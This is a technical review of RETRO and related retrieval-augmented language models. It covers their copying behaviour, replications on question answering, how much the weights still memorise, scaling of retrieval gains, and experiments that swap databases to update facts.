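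Copying is useful only if the model copies the right thing. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (Farahani and Johansson, 2024) studied how Atlas, another retrieval model, selects what to copy. Given a passage in which Milan became the capital of Sweden, Atlas named Milan as Sweden's capital with a probability of 0.95. When the passage made Milan the capital of Italy instead, Atlas answered "Stockholm". Atlas therefore has some way of checking whether a passage is relevant before it copies, but the check is crude, because a passage saying only that Milan had become well known in Sweden also produced "Milan", with a probability of 0.98.

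Some systems copy from retrieved text even when it is irrelevant. *When Retrieval Hurts* (2026) tests a program that writes reports on chest X-rays with the help of earlier reports. Relevant reports raised its clinical accuracy score from 0.20 to 0.40. Reports that did not fit the patient lowered the score to 0.04, and every report the program wrote from them repeated at least one of their findings.

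It may also be hard to make a model stop copying. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) changed the internal states of three small language models to push them towards either copying from a supplied text or recalling an answer from their weights. Copying was easier to trigger in all three. Recall needed a push ten times as strong, which worked only when applied at the words to be copied and made the output less fluent. None of the three models has RETRO's architecture.

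To generalise from its weights and its database together, as originally claimed, RETRO would have to do more than copy selectively. It would have to combine two passages, detect a conflict between them, or draw a conclusion that neither states. The token-level results show little sign of this in small RETRO models, and the chunk-level results for the large ones cannot distinguish it from copying short phrases. A passage that gives the year the tower opened will probably help RETRO write "1962", but there is much less reason to expect RETRO to work out the tower's age.

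## Written answers: question answering and replications

RETRO's lead in predicting text does not fully carry over to answering questions. Borgeaud and colleagues measured this on a single benchmark, Natural Questions. They fine-tuned the largest RETRO model for 25,000 steps, training all its weights further on the benchmark's own questions. For each question, RETRO received 20 Wikipedia passages from DPR through its cross-attention. An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches a reference answer, ignoring details such as capital letters and punctuation.

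RETRO answered 45.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 30.4% for the 7-billion-weight baseline, which had no passages to read ("closed-book"). The passages evidently supplied many answers that RETRO could not have given from its weights, but the comparison is weak evidence about RETRO's design, because any model might improve if it could read 20 relevant passages.

Compared with other systems that read passages, RETRO scored one point more than RAG and about six less than Fusion-in-Decoder, which reached 51.4% with roughly a tenth of RETRO's weights. Fusion-in-Decoder also kept improving as it received more passages, whereas RETRO gained nothing from more than 20. Borgeaud and colleagues suggest that RETRO relies too little on its encoder. Fusion-in-Decoder is built on T5, which is trained to fill gaps in a text that only its encoder has read, so the rest of the network has to use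 the encoder's output. RETRO is trained on running text and can predict most words from the words just before them. The researchers recommend looking for ways to make RETRO depend more on the retrieved passages.

They did not test this explanation. Another possible explanation is the size of the encoder, which is a large network in Fusion-in-Decoder but has only two layers in RETRO. RETRO may use its encoder's output too little, or that output may contain too little of the information needed to answer a question.

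### An independent replication

DeepMind released neither the code nor the weights, so a team led by NVIDIA researchers rebuilt RETRO from the published description. *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* covers four RETRO models with 148 million to 9.5 billion weights, trained on 330 billion tokens. For each one, the team trained an ordinary GPT model with the same main network, settings and number of steps. The database was the training text, so both models had the same information available in training.

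Retrieval again improved prediction of held-out text, lowering perplexity from 17.76 to 12.99 for the smallest pair of models, from 13.18 to 10.06 for the next and from 10.18 to 8.10 for the third. RETRO with 410 million weights slightly outperformed GPT with 1.3 billion, so retrieval helped about as much as tripling the model's size. Borgeaud and colleagues had found a benefit equal to a tenfold increase in size on some datasets, but their database had five times as many tokens.

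The replication also tested longer pieces of writing, which the original paper had illustrated only with samples. Each model continued 5,000 prompts by up to 200 tokens. The team counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. RETRO's rate of repetition was lower than GPT's at every size. For the largest models, it was 1.12% (56 texts), compared with 1.40% (70 texts) for GPT. This measure detects only loops at the end of a text, so it would probably miss the looser repetition in DeepMind's beaver example. Human judges rated the largest models almost equally fluent, with averages of 3.826 for RETRO and 3.818 for GPT on a scale from 1 to 5.

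The team tested factual accuracy by comparing the 1.5-billion-weight RETRO with its GPT counterpart on prompts about subjects in Wikipedia. A separate model judged whether each continuation followed from reference text. When the models always chose the most probable next token (greedy decoding), 16.66% of RETRO's continuations passed, against 12.91% of GPT's. RETRO also produced somewhat fewer names that did not appear in the reference text, with an error rate of 37.42% against 39.87%. RETRO's lead was smaller when the prompts were false, with 10.88% of its continuations passing against 8.75% of GPT's.

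The gain is modest, and the conditions favoured RETRO because the team gave it a database of Wikipedia text for this test, which the benchmark also uses to check facts. The lead nearly disappeared when the models picked tokens partly at random, as chatbots often do. In that setting, 3.11% of RETRO's continuations passed, compared with 2.93% of GPT's. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, RETRO improved by only about one percentage point.

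The team then ran nine standard tests without any fine-tuning. The paper classes two of them, HellaSwag and BoolQ, as knowledge-intensive. Averaged over the four model sizes, RETRO gained 1.8 percentage points on these two and 0.2 on the other seven. This pattern is expected if retrieval supplies facts, but the evidence for it is weak. HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a scene, is usually considered a test of common sense, and the largest RETRO did worse on it than GPT (70.6% against 72.3%). The largest RETRO's average over all nine tests was still half a point higher than GPT's, mainly because of two tests on which GPT scored no better than guessing.

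RETRO did have a clear advantage in coping with poor passages. When the team put the top search result in front of each HellaSwag question, the largest GPT's accuracy dropped from 72.3% to 24.1%, about what guessing would achieve with four options per question. The paper attributes the drop to noisy text taking up too much of GPT's attention. RETRO was trained with useless neighbours throughout and had evidently learned to give them little weight.

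### Moving one passage into the prompt

The replication's most informative result came from changing how passages enter the network. The team fine-tuned its models on Natural Questions and on TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, using passages retrieved by DPR. The standard RETRO processed all the passages through its encoder and cross-attention. A variant called RETRO++ put the best-ranked passage in the prompt, the text given to the main network before it generates an answer, and sent only the rest through the encoder. A third model was an ordinary GPT with only the best-ranked passage in its prompt.

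| Model | Route for the passages | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, closed-book | none | 36.1% | 45.1% |
| RETRO | all through cross-attention | 40.9% | 59.9% |
| GPT with retrieval | best passage in the prompt | 50.9% | 60.9% |
| RETRO++ | best passage in the prompt, others through cross-attention | 54.1% | 66.7% |

On Natural Questions, moving one passage into the prompt raised RETRO's score by 13.2 points. The plain GPT, given one passage, beat the standard RETRO by 10 points. DeepMind's RETRO, which had trained on more text, scored 45.5%, higher than the replication's RETRO but still well below GPT with one passage.

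The design suggests two reasons for this. A passage in the prompt goes through all 40 layers of the largest model's main network and can interact with the question at each one, while a passage read through cross-attention goes through only the encoder's two layers. Cross-attention also makes copying easiest when a passage lines up with the text being written, but the answer to a question can be anywhere in a passage.

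Cross-attention still helped on TriviaQA. The standard RETRO scored nearly 15 points higher than closed-book GPT and came within a point of GPT with a passage in its prompt, though RETRO had more passages to draw on. These extra passages helped in one of the paper's examples. When asked who invented the first home video security system, GPT answered "sanders associates", a company described in the first passage. RETRO++ correctly answered "marie van brittan brown", whose name was in the third passage.

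Because RETRO++ outperformed GPT, the paper concludes that training with retrieval from the start works better than adding it during fine-tuning. That may be right, but RETRO++ also received more passages, and the experiment does not separate the two advantages.

Exact match also adds some noise. Another example asks where the hotel used in the film *The Shining* is. GPT's "estes park colorado" counted as wrong and RETRO++'s "stanley hotel" as right, although the Stanley Hotel is in Estes Park. Two of the retrieved passages named a different building, the Timberline Lodge in Oregon, as the one in the film's exterior shots. GPT's answer does not appear in the passage it was given, so the answer probably came from its weights.

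If retrieved text can affect the answer only through cross-attention, RETRO can retrieve a passage that states the right fact and still answer incorrectly.

### Removing the encoder after training

The same NVIDIA group then built a much larger RETRO, described in *InstructRetro* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2023). They started from a GPT model with 43 billion weights, already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. They added an encoder and cross-attention, which brought the total to 48 billion weights, and trained the model on another 100 billion tokens with retrieval from a database of 1.2 trillion tokens. For comparison, they trained the original GPT on the same 100 billion tokens without retrieval.

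When Borgeaud and colleagues added retrieval to models that were already trained, a procedure they call RETRO-fitting, they trained only the new weights. Wang and colleagues trained all the weights, which gave lower perplexity in a test with a smaller model. Retrieval increased the computing needed for this last stage of training by 31%, but the total rose by only 2.6% because the stage covered a twelfth of the training text.

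Wang and colleagues then used 128,000 examples of conversations and tasks for instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The examples did not come with useful neighbours, so they switched the encoder off for this stage. They tested the finished model with the encoder on and off. The prompt contained the relevant text in both cases, and switching the encoder on also gave the model two passages through cross-attention. The first two rows below are exact-match scores, and the others are F1 scores, which give partial credit for shared words.

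| Benchmark | GPT (43B) | RETRO, encoder on (48B) | RETRO, encoder off (43B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0 | 38.6 | 38.9 |
| TriviaQA | 78.1 | 77.8 | 78.3 |
| NewsQA | 52.4 | 57.0 | 57.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 70.7 | 74.8 | 75.6 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 72.4 | 76.4 | 77.1 |
| Quoref | 71.5 | 76.1 | 76.2 |
| NarrativeQA | 53.9 | 59.8 | 60.0 |
| DROP | 51.8 | 54.6 | 54.8 |

The model did slightly better on every benchmark with the encoder off. In that setting RETRO is an ordinary GPT-style network of the same size as the comparison model, yet it scored about 7% higher on average. Wang and colleagues suggest that training with retrieval made the main network better at using information in its context. The sizes of the gains support this. RETRO beat the comparison model by 3 to 6 points on the six benchmarks that supply a text to read, but by 1.9 points on Natural Questions and 0.2 on TriviaQA,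 where the model needs broad factual knowledge and a search engine must find the passages.

The encoder may still be able to deliver facts. Its passages largely duplicated what was already in the prompt, and instruction tuning had changed the main network while the encoder was off, so the two parts may no longer have worked well together. Still, the result weakens the case for RETRO's design, because the best version of the largest RETRO has no cross-attention and gets outside text only through the prompt.

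*GPT vs RETRO* (Ficek, Zeng and Kuchaiev, 2024) compared the two routes more directly. It gave the five best passages for each question to matching GPT and RETRO models from the InstructRetro project, taken before instruction tuning. GPT received the passages in its prompt and RETRO received them through cross-attention. The scores below are averages over six benchmarks of question answering and summarisation. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

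| Size (GPT / RETRO) | GPT, untuned | RETRO, untuned | GPT, after LoRA | RETRO, after LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B / 0.9B | 6.5 | 8.6 | 31.7 | 26.0 |
| 2.3B / 2.5B | 12.2 | 14.5 | 33.9 | 28.5 |
| 8.5B / 9.5B | 17.6 | 17.0 | 40.9 | 34.2 |
| 22B / 24B | 17.7 | 20.2 | 41.6 | 36.5 |
| 43B / 48B | 17.7 | 21.8 | 43.7 | 37.4 |

Before tuning, RETRO scored higher than GPT at four of the five sizes, as one would expect from a model trained with retrieved text. All these scores are low, partly because untuned models often give correct answers in the wrong format. After tuning with LoRA, GPT led by 5 to 7 points at every size. Training all the weights instead did not help RETRO catch up. At the middle size, GPT then scored 42.0 and RETRO 31.7.

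Ficek and colleagues suggest that GPT had more room to improve because it had not trained with retrieval before. That would explain why GPT gained more, but not why its final scores were higher. More likely, putting passages in the prompt works better when a model has to read them closely, which also fits the results for RETRO++. GPT learned to use its passages from about 1,000 to 79,000 training examples per benchmark, so RETRO's long training with retrieval brought little lasting advantage on these tasks.

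### Retrieval into the prompt

Putting text in the prompt also works with any language model and requires no change to the network. Its main drawback was the limited length of prompts, but models can now take longer ones. Xu, Ping and colleagues (2023) found in *Retrieval meets Long Context Large Language Models* that a model with room for about 4,000 tokens plus simple retrieval could match one with room for 16,000 on tasks with long documents. Retrieval also helped models with longer prompts. By 2025, elaborate ways of preparing the text seemed unnecessary. Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025) found in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* that simply retrieving passages and putting them in the prompt in their original order matched or beat two more complicated systems on several benchmarks.

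Widely used services work this way in 2026. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says that in its Bedrock service the model first identifies that a question needs current information. Bedrock then writes a search query, retrieves matching web content and adds extracts to the model's prompt, along with their titles and addresses. The model uses this material to write an answer with citations. Microsoft offers a simple mode that passes the user's question straight to the search engine, and another in which a reasoning model runs several searches and decides after each one whether to continue. For questions that need several sources, OpenAI recommends a reasoning model such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which can refine its searches as it reads the results.

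RETRO's own architecture has been adopted little by comparison. NVIDIA's documentation page *core.models.retro.model* lists a RETRO model that developers can build on, but the descriptions of the services above don't mention anything like chunked cross-attention. Research has also largely moved to putting retrieved text in the prompt. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* cites RETRO as an example of moving knowledge out of the weights, but its own models are ordinary transformers with five retrieved passages placed before each question.

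Some research still uses RETRO's idea of reading stored text through cross-attention. *Retrieval from Within* (2026) describes a model that reads passages encoded in advance and also uses its own attention to find them. The system adds 64 trained tokens to the question and scores each stored passage by how well it matches the attention queries that these tokens produce. Training the search component adjusts only about 164,000 weights. RETRO's separate BERT retriever can't adapt to the model in this way. The newer system's encoder is also much larger than RETRO's and comes from a model with 4 billion weights for reading and another 4 billion for writing. Unlike RETRO, the system is trained specifically on questions and answers.

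With search tools, as with RETRO, the text stays outside the network and anyone can change it without retraining, which is the property that matters most for managing facts. Search tools also improve on RETRO by letting the model write its own queries and compare passages in full. Passages in the prompt go through every layer of the main network, which takes more computation per retrieved token but lets the model read them more thoroughly.

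An operator has less control over a live web search than over a private database, because other people write and delete the pages. OpenAI's agent settings restore part of that control by letting developers restrict a search to as many as 100 chosen websites, or have it use saved copies of pages instead of the live internet. A company can also search its own documents and put the results in the prompt, which gives it about as much control over the text as RETRO's operator would have.

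The larger difference is when retrieval happens. RETRO searches after every 64 tokens, whatever the subject, and trains with retrieved text from the beginning. A model with a search tool first learns many facts in ordinary training, and afterwards searches only when it generates a search request. If its weights contain an outdated fact and it answers without searching, correcting the web page doesn't change the answer.

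## What the weights keep

If RETRO's weights stored the same facts as its database, outdated facts in the weights would be a problem for RETRO too. Switching retrieval off tests this directly. An ordinary transformer has to keep all its knowledge in its weights, so if RETRO kept its facts in the database instead, it should predict text worse than an ordinary transformer when retrieval is off.

### RETRO with retrieval switched off

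Borgeaud and colleagues made this comparison at all four model sizes. Without its encoder and cross-attention, RETRO[OFF] is a transformer as large as the baseline, trained on the same amount of text. Each cell below gives the baseline's score, then RETRO[OFF]'s.

| Test | 172M | 425M | 1.5B | 7.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (bits-per-byte) | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.92 → 0.92 | 0.84 → 0.84 | 0.78 → 0.78 |
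| Curation Corpus (bits-per-byte) | 0.69 → 0.68 | 0.63 → 0.64 | 0.56 → 0.57 | 0.52 → 0.51 |
| Wikipedia, September 2021 (bits-per-byte) | 0.85 → 0.86 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.71 → 0.71 | 0.65 → 0.65 |
| Wikitext103 (perplexity) | 25.62 → 25.88 | 19.29 → 19.78 | 13.98 → 13.89 | 10.65 → 10.40 |
| Lambada (accuracy) | 42% → 47% | 51% → 54% | 61% → 63% | 69% → 70% |

RETRO[OFF] and the baseline score the same on C4 at every size. On the other datasets, the differences are small and go in both directions, except on Lambada, where RETRO[OFF] is always ahead. At the smallest size, the full model gains ten points over the baseline on Lambada, and RETRO[OFF] gains five. The paper does not explain RETRO[OFF]'s gain.

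Borgeaud and colleagues present this as an advantage because RETRO still works without a database. But it is discouraging for anyone who wants to manage facts as text, because RETRO's weights hold as much as those of a model that never had a database, as far as these scores can show.

### Why RETRO still memorises

RETRO's training penalises it for every token it predicts badly, including tokens that it could have looked up. The network gives each token in its vocabulary a score $z$, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the correct token gets the probability $p$, the loss is $-\log p$, and it changes with that token's score as follows:

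$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = p - 1$$

Training therefore pushes the correct token's score up with a strength of $1 - p$. If the weights alone would give "Seattle" a probability of 0.2, the push is 0.8. If a retrieved passage raises the probability to 0.95, the push falls to 0.05, a sixteenth as strong. A good passage can thus greatly weaken the pressure to memorise a word, but it never reverses it, because training does not penalise RETRO for knowing a fact that is also in the database.

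Most tokens don't get such a helpful passage. A database of 360 billion tokens improved the largest model's score on C4 by only 5%, and one of 900 billion improved it by only 9%. The database used in training was between these sizes, at 600 billion tokens, so for most tokens the pressure to memorise was probably close to that in ordinary training.

RETRO also has to predict the first chunk of every sequence without neighbours, which is one chunk in 32, or about 13 billion of the 419 billion training tokens. The opening of a document often contains its main facts. In the Wikipedia article on *Great Circle*, for example, the first 64 tokens include the author, publisher and publication date. When a training sequence starts with an article like this, RETRO can only get such details from its weights.

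Finally, the training database comes from the same collection as the training text, so RETRO still has to predict many of the facts it can look up. Removing the pressure to learn these facts requires changing the training objective. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao et al., 2026) does this by leaving the tokens of marked facts out of the loss.

### Adding retrieval to a finished model

RETRO-fitting, which adds retrieval to an existing model, shows that the gains from retrieval depend little on what the weights store. Borgeaud and colleagues froze all the weights in their trained baselines, then added an encoder and cross-attention layers with random starting values and trained only those. The added parts make up less than 10% of the weights in the largest model. The training used 6 million sequences, about 3% of the number used to train the original model. The converted models soon overtook their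 baselines and came close to RETRO models trained from scratch.

A model converted in this way can't have moved any facts out of its weights, because the original weights never change. With retrieval off, it makes exactly the same predictions as before. RETRO models trained from scratch could store fewer facts and use the space for something else, but they are only slightly better than converted ones, so most of the gain probably comes from learning to read the retrieved passages.

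Borgeaud and colleagues also tried training all the weights at this stage. The models then got worse at predicting text without retrieval, and the researchers preferred the frozen version. Some facts may have left the weights in these runs, but further training often makes a network forget things even without a database, and the paper doesn't give scores that would separate the two explanations.

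### Averages can hide lost facts

However, a model's average prediction score is weak evidence of whether its weights store a particular fact. Suppose a model needs 780 bits to predict 1,000 bytes of text, which is 0.78 bits per byte. If it loses one fact, so that the probability it assigns to "Seattle" drops from 1/2 to 1/16, it needs 783 bits, and the score still rounds to 0.78. RETRO[OFF] could therefore match the baseline on C4 while missing one such fact about every 170 words. It could be missing more if it predicted other words better than the baseline does.

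Samuel, Charpentier and Wold (2024) found such a trade-off in *More Room for Language*. They trained small models to fill in hidden words in Wikipedia text. Some of the models also received a paraphrase of the complete passage through cross-attention, to simulate a perfect search result. The paraphrases kept the meaning but used mostly different wording, so the models could not simply copy them. The researchers then removed the paraphrases and tested what each model had learned.

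The table shows results for the largest models tested, which have 98 million weights. The fact scores come from prompts with a missing word. A model gets 100 points for a prompt if the right word is its first choice, 50 if it is the second, 33 if it is the third, and so on. The grammar score measures how well a simple program can recover the structure of a sentence from the model's vectors.

| Passages available in training | Facts (T-REx) | Facts (SQuAD) | Grammar | Lambada |
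|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 32.1 | 78.1 | 46.0 |
| Half paraphrases, half random text | 49.1 | 23.2 | 79.8 | 43.2 |
| Three quarters paraphrases | 48.3 | 23.4 | 79.9 | 40.6 |
| All paraphrases | 41.5 | 15.8 | 80.2 | 37.5 |

The model trained with perfect retrieval recalled far fewer facts and scored slightly higher on grammar. Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann take this as a sign that training with retrieval moves knowledge out of the weights and so allows smaller models. The result is the best evidence that facts can be separated from the weights without a special training objective, and it shows that equal average scores for RETRO and its baseline don't rule out such a separation.

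But the conditions were much more favourable than RETRO's, because each paraphrase restated the passage the model had to complete, whereas RETRO's neighbours resemble the chunk before the one it is predicting. When half of the passages were random, the loss of facts was only 37% as large on T-REx and 55% as large on SQuAD. RETRO's neighbours are rarely random but also rarely complete restatements, so the effect is probably smaller than with perfect retrieval.

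Other differences between the two experiments suggest that RETRO relies less on its passages than Samuel and colleagues' models do. Without retrieval, their models became worse at Lambada, the largest by 8.5 points, while RETRO[OFF] did better than its baseline. Their models also performed poorly when the researchers just removed the cross-attention, so the researchers had to train a simple layer to replace it. RETRO doesn't need a replacement layer, perhaps because its training includes working without passages at the start of every sequence.

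Borgeaud and colleagues report no question-answering score for RETRO[OFF], which would have been a more direct test, but they give one example of something its weights lack. Prompted with the opening lines of *Hamlet*, the largest RETRO continued the scene correctly when it had retrieval. Using only its weights, it reproduced the play's style but not its words, inventing a conversation in which Francisco keeps telling Bernardo "Approach me not". The paper has no matching sample from the baseline, so an ordinary model of that size might have done no better.

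### Retrieving what a model has already read

A database can help a model that has already trained on everything in it, because training doesn't store every detail reliably. Several studies have measured how much it helps, but all but one of those described here used ordinary transformers that read retrieved passages in their prompts.

Shao and colleagues showed in 2024 that a database can make up for a smaller model. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, Llama-2 7B with a database of less than 100 billion tokens beat both Llama-2 13B and the newer Llama-3 8B without one. With the full 1.4 trillion tokens, its TriviaQA score rose from 64.1% to 77.0%. Adding text to the database also took little compute. A retriever with 177 million weights reads each token once, while training takes a forward and a backward pass through the whole language model. By the usual estimates of two operations per weight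 for reading and six for training, indexing a token takes about 1/120 of the compute needed to train a 7-billion-weight model on it.

Shao and colleagues conjecture that storing facts in a database takes less computation than memorising them, provided the model can reason with what it retrieves. That ability has to be in the weights. On the two factual benchmarks, Pythia models trained on up to 300 billion tokens used retrieval about as well as OLMo models trained on more and better text did for the same amount of computation. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, even the Pythia model with 12 billion weights still scored close to chance with retrieval, while OLMo improved.

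That study did not separate new text from text that the models had already trained on. Fang and colleagues did so by using the same datasets for training and retrieval. Their five models all gained on MMLU:

| Weights | Training tokens | MMLU without retrieval | MMLU with retrieval | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 147 billion | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.3 |
| 12.6 billion | 252 billion | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.2 |
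| 23.3 billion | 503 billion | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.7 |
| 36.8 billion | 786 billion | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.2 |
| 77.8 billion | 1,573 billion | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.9 |

The researchers calculated the multiplier by fitting a curve to the scores without retrieval and reading off how much training computation a model would need to match the score with retrieval. The smallest model would need 5.3 times as much to reach 60.6%. The average multiplier is 4.9, but it falls to 2.9 for the largest model. That last figure is less certain because it relies on extending the curve well beyond the largest model the researchers trained.

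The smaller models had trained on only part of the datasets, so some of the retrieved text was new to them. Fang and colleagues tested whether this explained the gain from retrieval by letting the smallest model search only the text it had trained on. It scored 58.6%, keeping 83% of the gain it got from the full database. Evidently, the model had not retained everything it needed from its training text.

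Rare facts show the problem most clearly. Using only its weights, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. With retrieval and a second model to rerank the passages, it answered 74.0%. More than 70% of the answers are in Wikipedia. Fang and colleagues do not know exactly what Llama trained on, but think it probably overlapped heavily with their database.

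In Fang and colleagues' experiments, retrieval helped more on science and mathematics questions, with an average multiplier of 6.2, than on humanities questions, with 2.5. They suggest that, besides supplying missing facts, reading a relevant passage may give the model more opportunity to process a problem. If so, retrieval can help even with knowledge that the weights already hold.

The 48-billion-weight RETRO of Wang and colleagues provides similar evidence for RETRO's own design. Its database was the text collection used to train the original GPT model, minus 1% held out for testing, so the model had already trained on most of this text before the researchers added retrieval. Retrieval still lowered perplexity on the held-out text to about the level of GPT models with four times as many weights. This advantage did not shrink as the models grew from 8 billion to 48 billion weights. Some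 of the advantage may come from near-copies of the test text in the database, since a large model can predict text much better when it retrieves a near-copy.

### How the gain depends on size and training

The most systematic study is *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, which covers models from 30 million to 3 billion weights, trained on up to 100 billion tokens. The researchers took the training text and the database from the same collection of web pages. They varied the amount of each and tested the models on nine question-answering and reasoning benchmarks. From the results they fitted a formula for the loss $L$, which measures how poorly a model predicts the correct answer:

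$$L = P - \frac{C\,\log(1+\eta r)}{n^{\delta}\,s^{\zeta}}$$

$$P = L_0 + \frac{A}{n^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{d^{\beta}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of weights, $d$ the number of training tokens and $r$ the number of tokens in the database, all in billions, while $s$ is a tenth of the number of training tokens per weight. $P$ is the loss without retrieval. It falls as the model or its training text grows, but never below $L_0$. The rest of the formula is the gain from retrieval, and its parts work as follows:

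- $C$ sets the overall size of the gain on a given benchmark.
- $\delta$ describes how the gain changes with model size. When it is positive, smaller models gain more.
- $\zeta$ does the same for training tokens per weight. When it is positive, lightly trained models gain more.
- The logarithm makes each doubling of a large database add the same small amount, at a rate that depends on $\eta$.

On Natural Questions, $\delta$ is 0.604 and $\zeta$ is 0.258. Other things equal, a model with a tenth as many weights gains about four times as much from retrieval ($10^{0.604} \approx 4.0$), and a model with ten times as much training text per weight gains 55% as much ($10^{-0.258} \approx 0.55$). Both exponents are positive on seven of the nine benchmarks, as one would expect if the database mainly makes up for what the weights don't store. But retrieval improved accuracy on multiple-choice questions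 most in larger, better-trained models, presumably because a model has to be fairly capable to use a helpful passage to pick the right choice.

With one database token per model weight, a median of 91% of the largest gain was already present. Shao and colleagues found that larger databases kept helping without obvious saturation, but they plotted database size on a logarithmic scale, where steady progress means that each tenfold increase adds a similar amount. Both results are therefore compatible with shrinking returns for each added token.

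The formula summarizes these experiments and is not a general law. It predicts results for unseen combinations of model size and training length with an average error of 6%, but the error rises to 11% when the researchers leave out a whole model size and try to predict it. The estimates of $\eta$ all hit the upper limit the researchers set, so the data don't show how small a database can be before it stops helping. The amount of computation needed also depends on the set-up. This study used a retriever with 8 billion weights. For the 30-million-weight model, building the largest database it searched took 12 times as much computation as training the model. For the 3-billion-weight model, which searched a much larger database, building the database took only a quarter as much computation as training.

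Text they had already trained on gave the three largest models 72% to 92% of the gain they got from new text. The researchers call the rest of the gain the "novelty premium". It was largest in lightly trained models and generally approached zero as training continued.

The largest RETRO trained on about 56 tokens per weight, and in these experiments the novelty premium was already small at that ratio. The comparison isn't exact, because RETRO is larger, reads its passages through cross-attention and trained with retrieval from the start. But its scores with retrieval off give no sign that training with retrieval stopped its weights from learning facts. Most likely, RETRO's database mostly duplicates what the weights have learned, and helps by supplying exact wording and details that the weights hold only weakly.

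Editing the database probably gives an operator more control over rare facts than over common ones. So many documents mention that the Space Needle is in Seattle that RETRO almost certainly stores this fact in its weights too, so editing the database changes only one of two copies. When a detail appeared only once or twice in the training text, the database may hold the only copy the model can use.

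## Changing the database to change the answers

Borgeaud and colleagues argue that updating the database "may be sufficient" to keep RETRO current, but they report no experiment that changes a fact in the database and checks whether RETRO's answer changes. When they swapped databases, they measured only how well the model predicted text. Most of the direct tests of updating use other retrieval models, and their results depend heavily on the kind of question and on what the weights already hold.

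### Swapping one Wikipedia for another

In an early test of RAG, Lewis and colleagues asked questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" about 82 countries whose leaders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. RAG correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders when it used Wikipedia from 2016, and 68% of the 2018 leaders when it used Wikipedia from 2018. With the wrong year's Wikipedia, it named only 12% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders.

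*Atlas* reports a larger test using fill-in-the-blank questions from a collection called TempLAMA. The researchers kept only questions whose answers differed between 2017 and 2020, such as which team the footballer Theo Walcott played for (Arsenal in 2017, Everton in 2020). They used 248 questions for training and 806 for testing, and compared Atlas with a closed-book T5 of the same size (11 billion weights). The table shows how often each model gave the 2017 answer and the 2020 answer.

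| Answers used in training | Wikipedia used in the test | T5, 2017 answer | Atlas, 2017 answer | T5, 2020 answer | Atlas, 2020 answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2017 | 12.1% | 57.7% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| 2017 | 2020 | 12.1% | 10.2% | 2.9% | 53.1% |
| 2020 | 2017 | 4.8% | 50.1% | 3.6% | 4.2% |
| 2020 | 2020 | 4.8% | 3.5% | 3.6% | 60.5% |

Replacing Atlas's copy of Wikipedia with an older or newer one changed its answers to match, with no change to its weights. After training on 2017 answers, Atlas gave the 2020 answer 1.5% of the time with the old Wikipedia and 53.1% of the time with the new one. The swap can't affect T5's scores because T5 doesn't search Wikipedia.

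The year of the training answers still had some influence. With the 2020 Wikipedia, the version trained on 2017 answers gave the outdated answer 10.2% of the time, compared with 3.5% for the version trained on 2020 answers. The choice of questions also made the swap fairly easy. T5 could give the 2017 answer to only about one question in eight, so the weights probably held no strong memory of most of these facts for the new passage to override.

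### Swapping RETRO's database

The closest evidence for RETRO's own design comes from NVIDIA's replication, *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* The team ran its 1.5-billion-weight model with several databases without changing the weights. The TruthfulQA column shows how often a model gave the true answer a higher probability than any of the false ones. The other columns show how often a model continued a prompt with toxic text.

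| Model and database | TruthfulQA | Toxic text, all prompts | Toxic text, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, no database | 23.4% | 37% | 74% |
| RETRO, its own training text | 24.8% | 40% | 76% |
| RETRO, DPR's database | 24.5% | not reported | not reported |
| RETRO, Wikipedia | 24.2% | 35% | 73% |

Changing the database changed RETRO's TruthfulQA score by only 0.6 points, but that benchmark is a poor test of updating because it includes questions such as "Are you an artificial intelligence?", which no database can answer. The database had a larger effect on toxicity. RETRO wrote toxic text more often than GPT when it used its training text as the database, and slightly less often when it used Wikipedia. The passages it retrieved from the training text were also more toxic, with an average toxicity score of 0.177, compared with 0.132 for Wikipedia. Changing the database therefore changes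 what RETRO writes, but the differences in toxicity are a few points and concern tone rather than facts.

### Harder questions

Swapping the database works less well on the questions people type into search engines. *SituatedQA* (2021) tested a system pairing the DPR retriever with a reader trained on answers from about 2018. On 209 questions whose answers had changed since then, replacing the 2018 Wikipedia with one from February 2021 raised accuracy only from 7.2% to 11.5%. Fine-tuning on newer data raised it further, to 17.2%. *SituatedQA* concludes that updating the text alone "is not sufficient". The system was also weak on questions whose answers had not changed, scoring only 26.6% with the new Wikipedia.

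If DPR gives an old answer after an operator updates the database, the answer didn't come from the reader's weights, because the reader copies its answer from a retrieved passage. More likely, the search missed the right passage, or the reader picked the wrong name from a passage that mentioned several.

In *StreamingQA*, Liška, Kočiský and colleagues (2022) tested the effects of new text and new weights separately. They collected about 11 million news articles from 2007 to 2020, along with questions dated to particular days in 2020. They trained language models on the articles up to the end of 2019, then added the 2020 articles to the search index. Some systems kept the old language model, while others used one also trained on the new articles. Adding the articles to the index produced most of the improvement on questions about recent events, but retraining the language model improved every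 system further.

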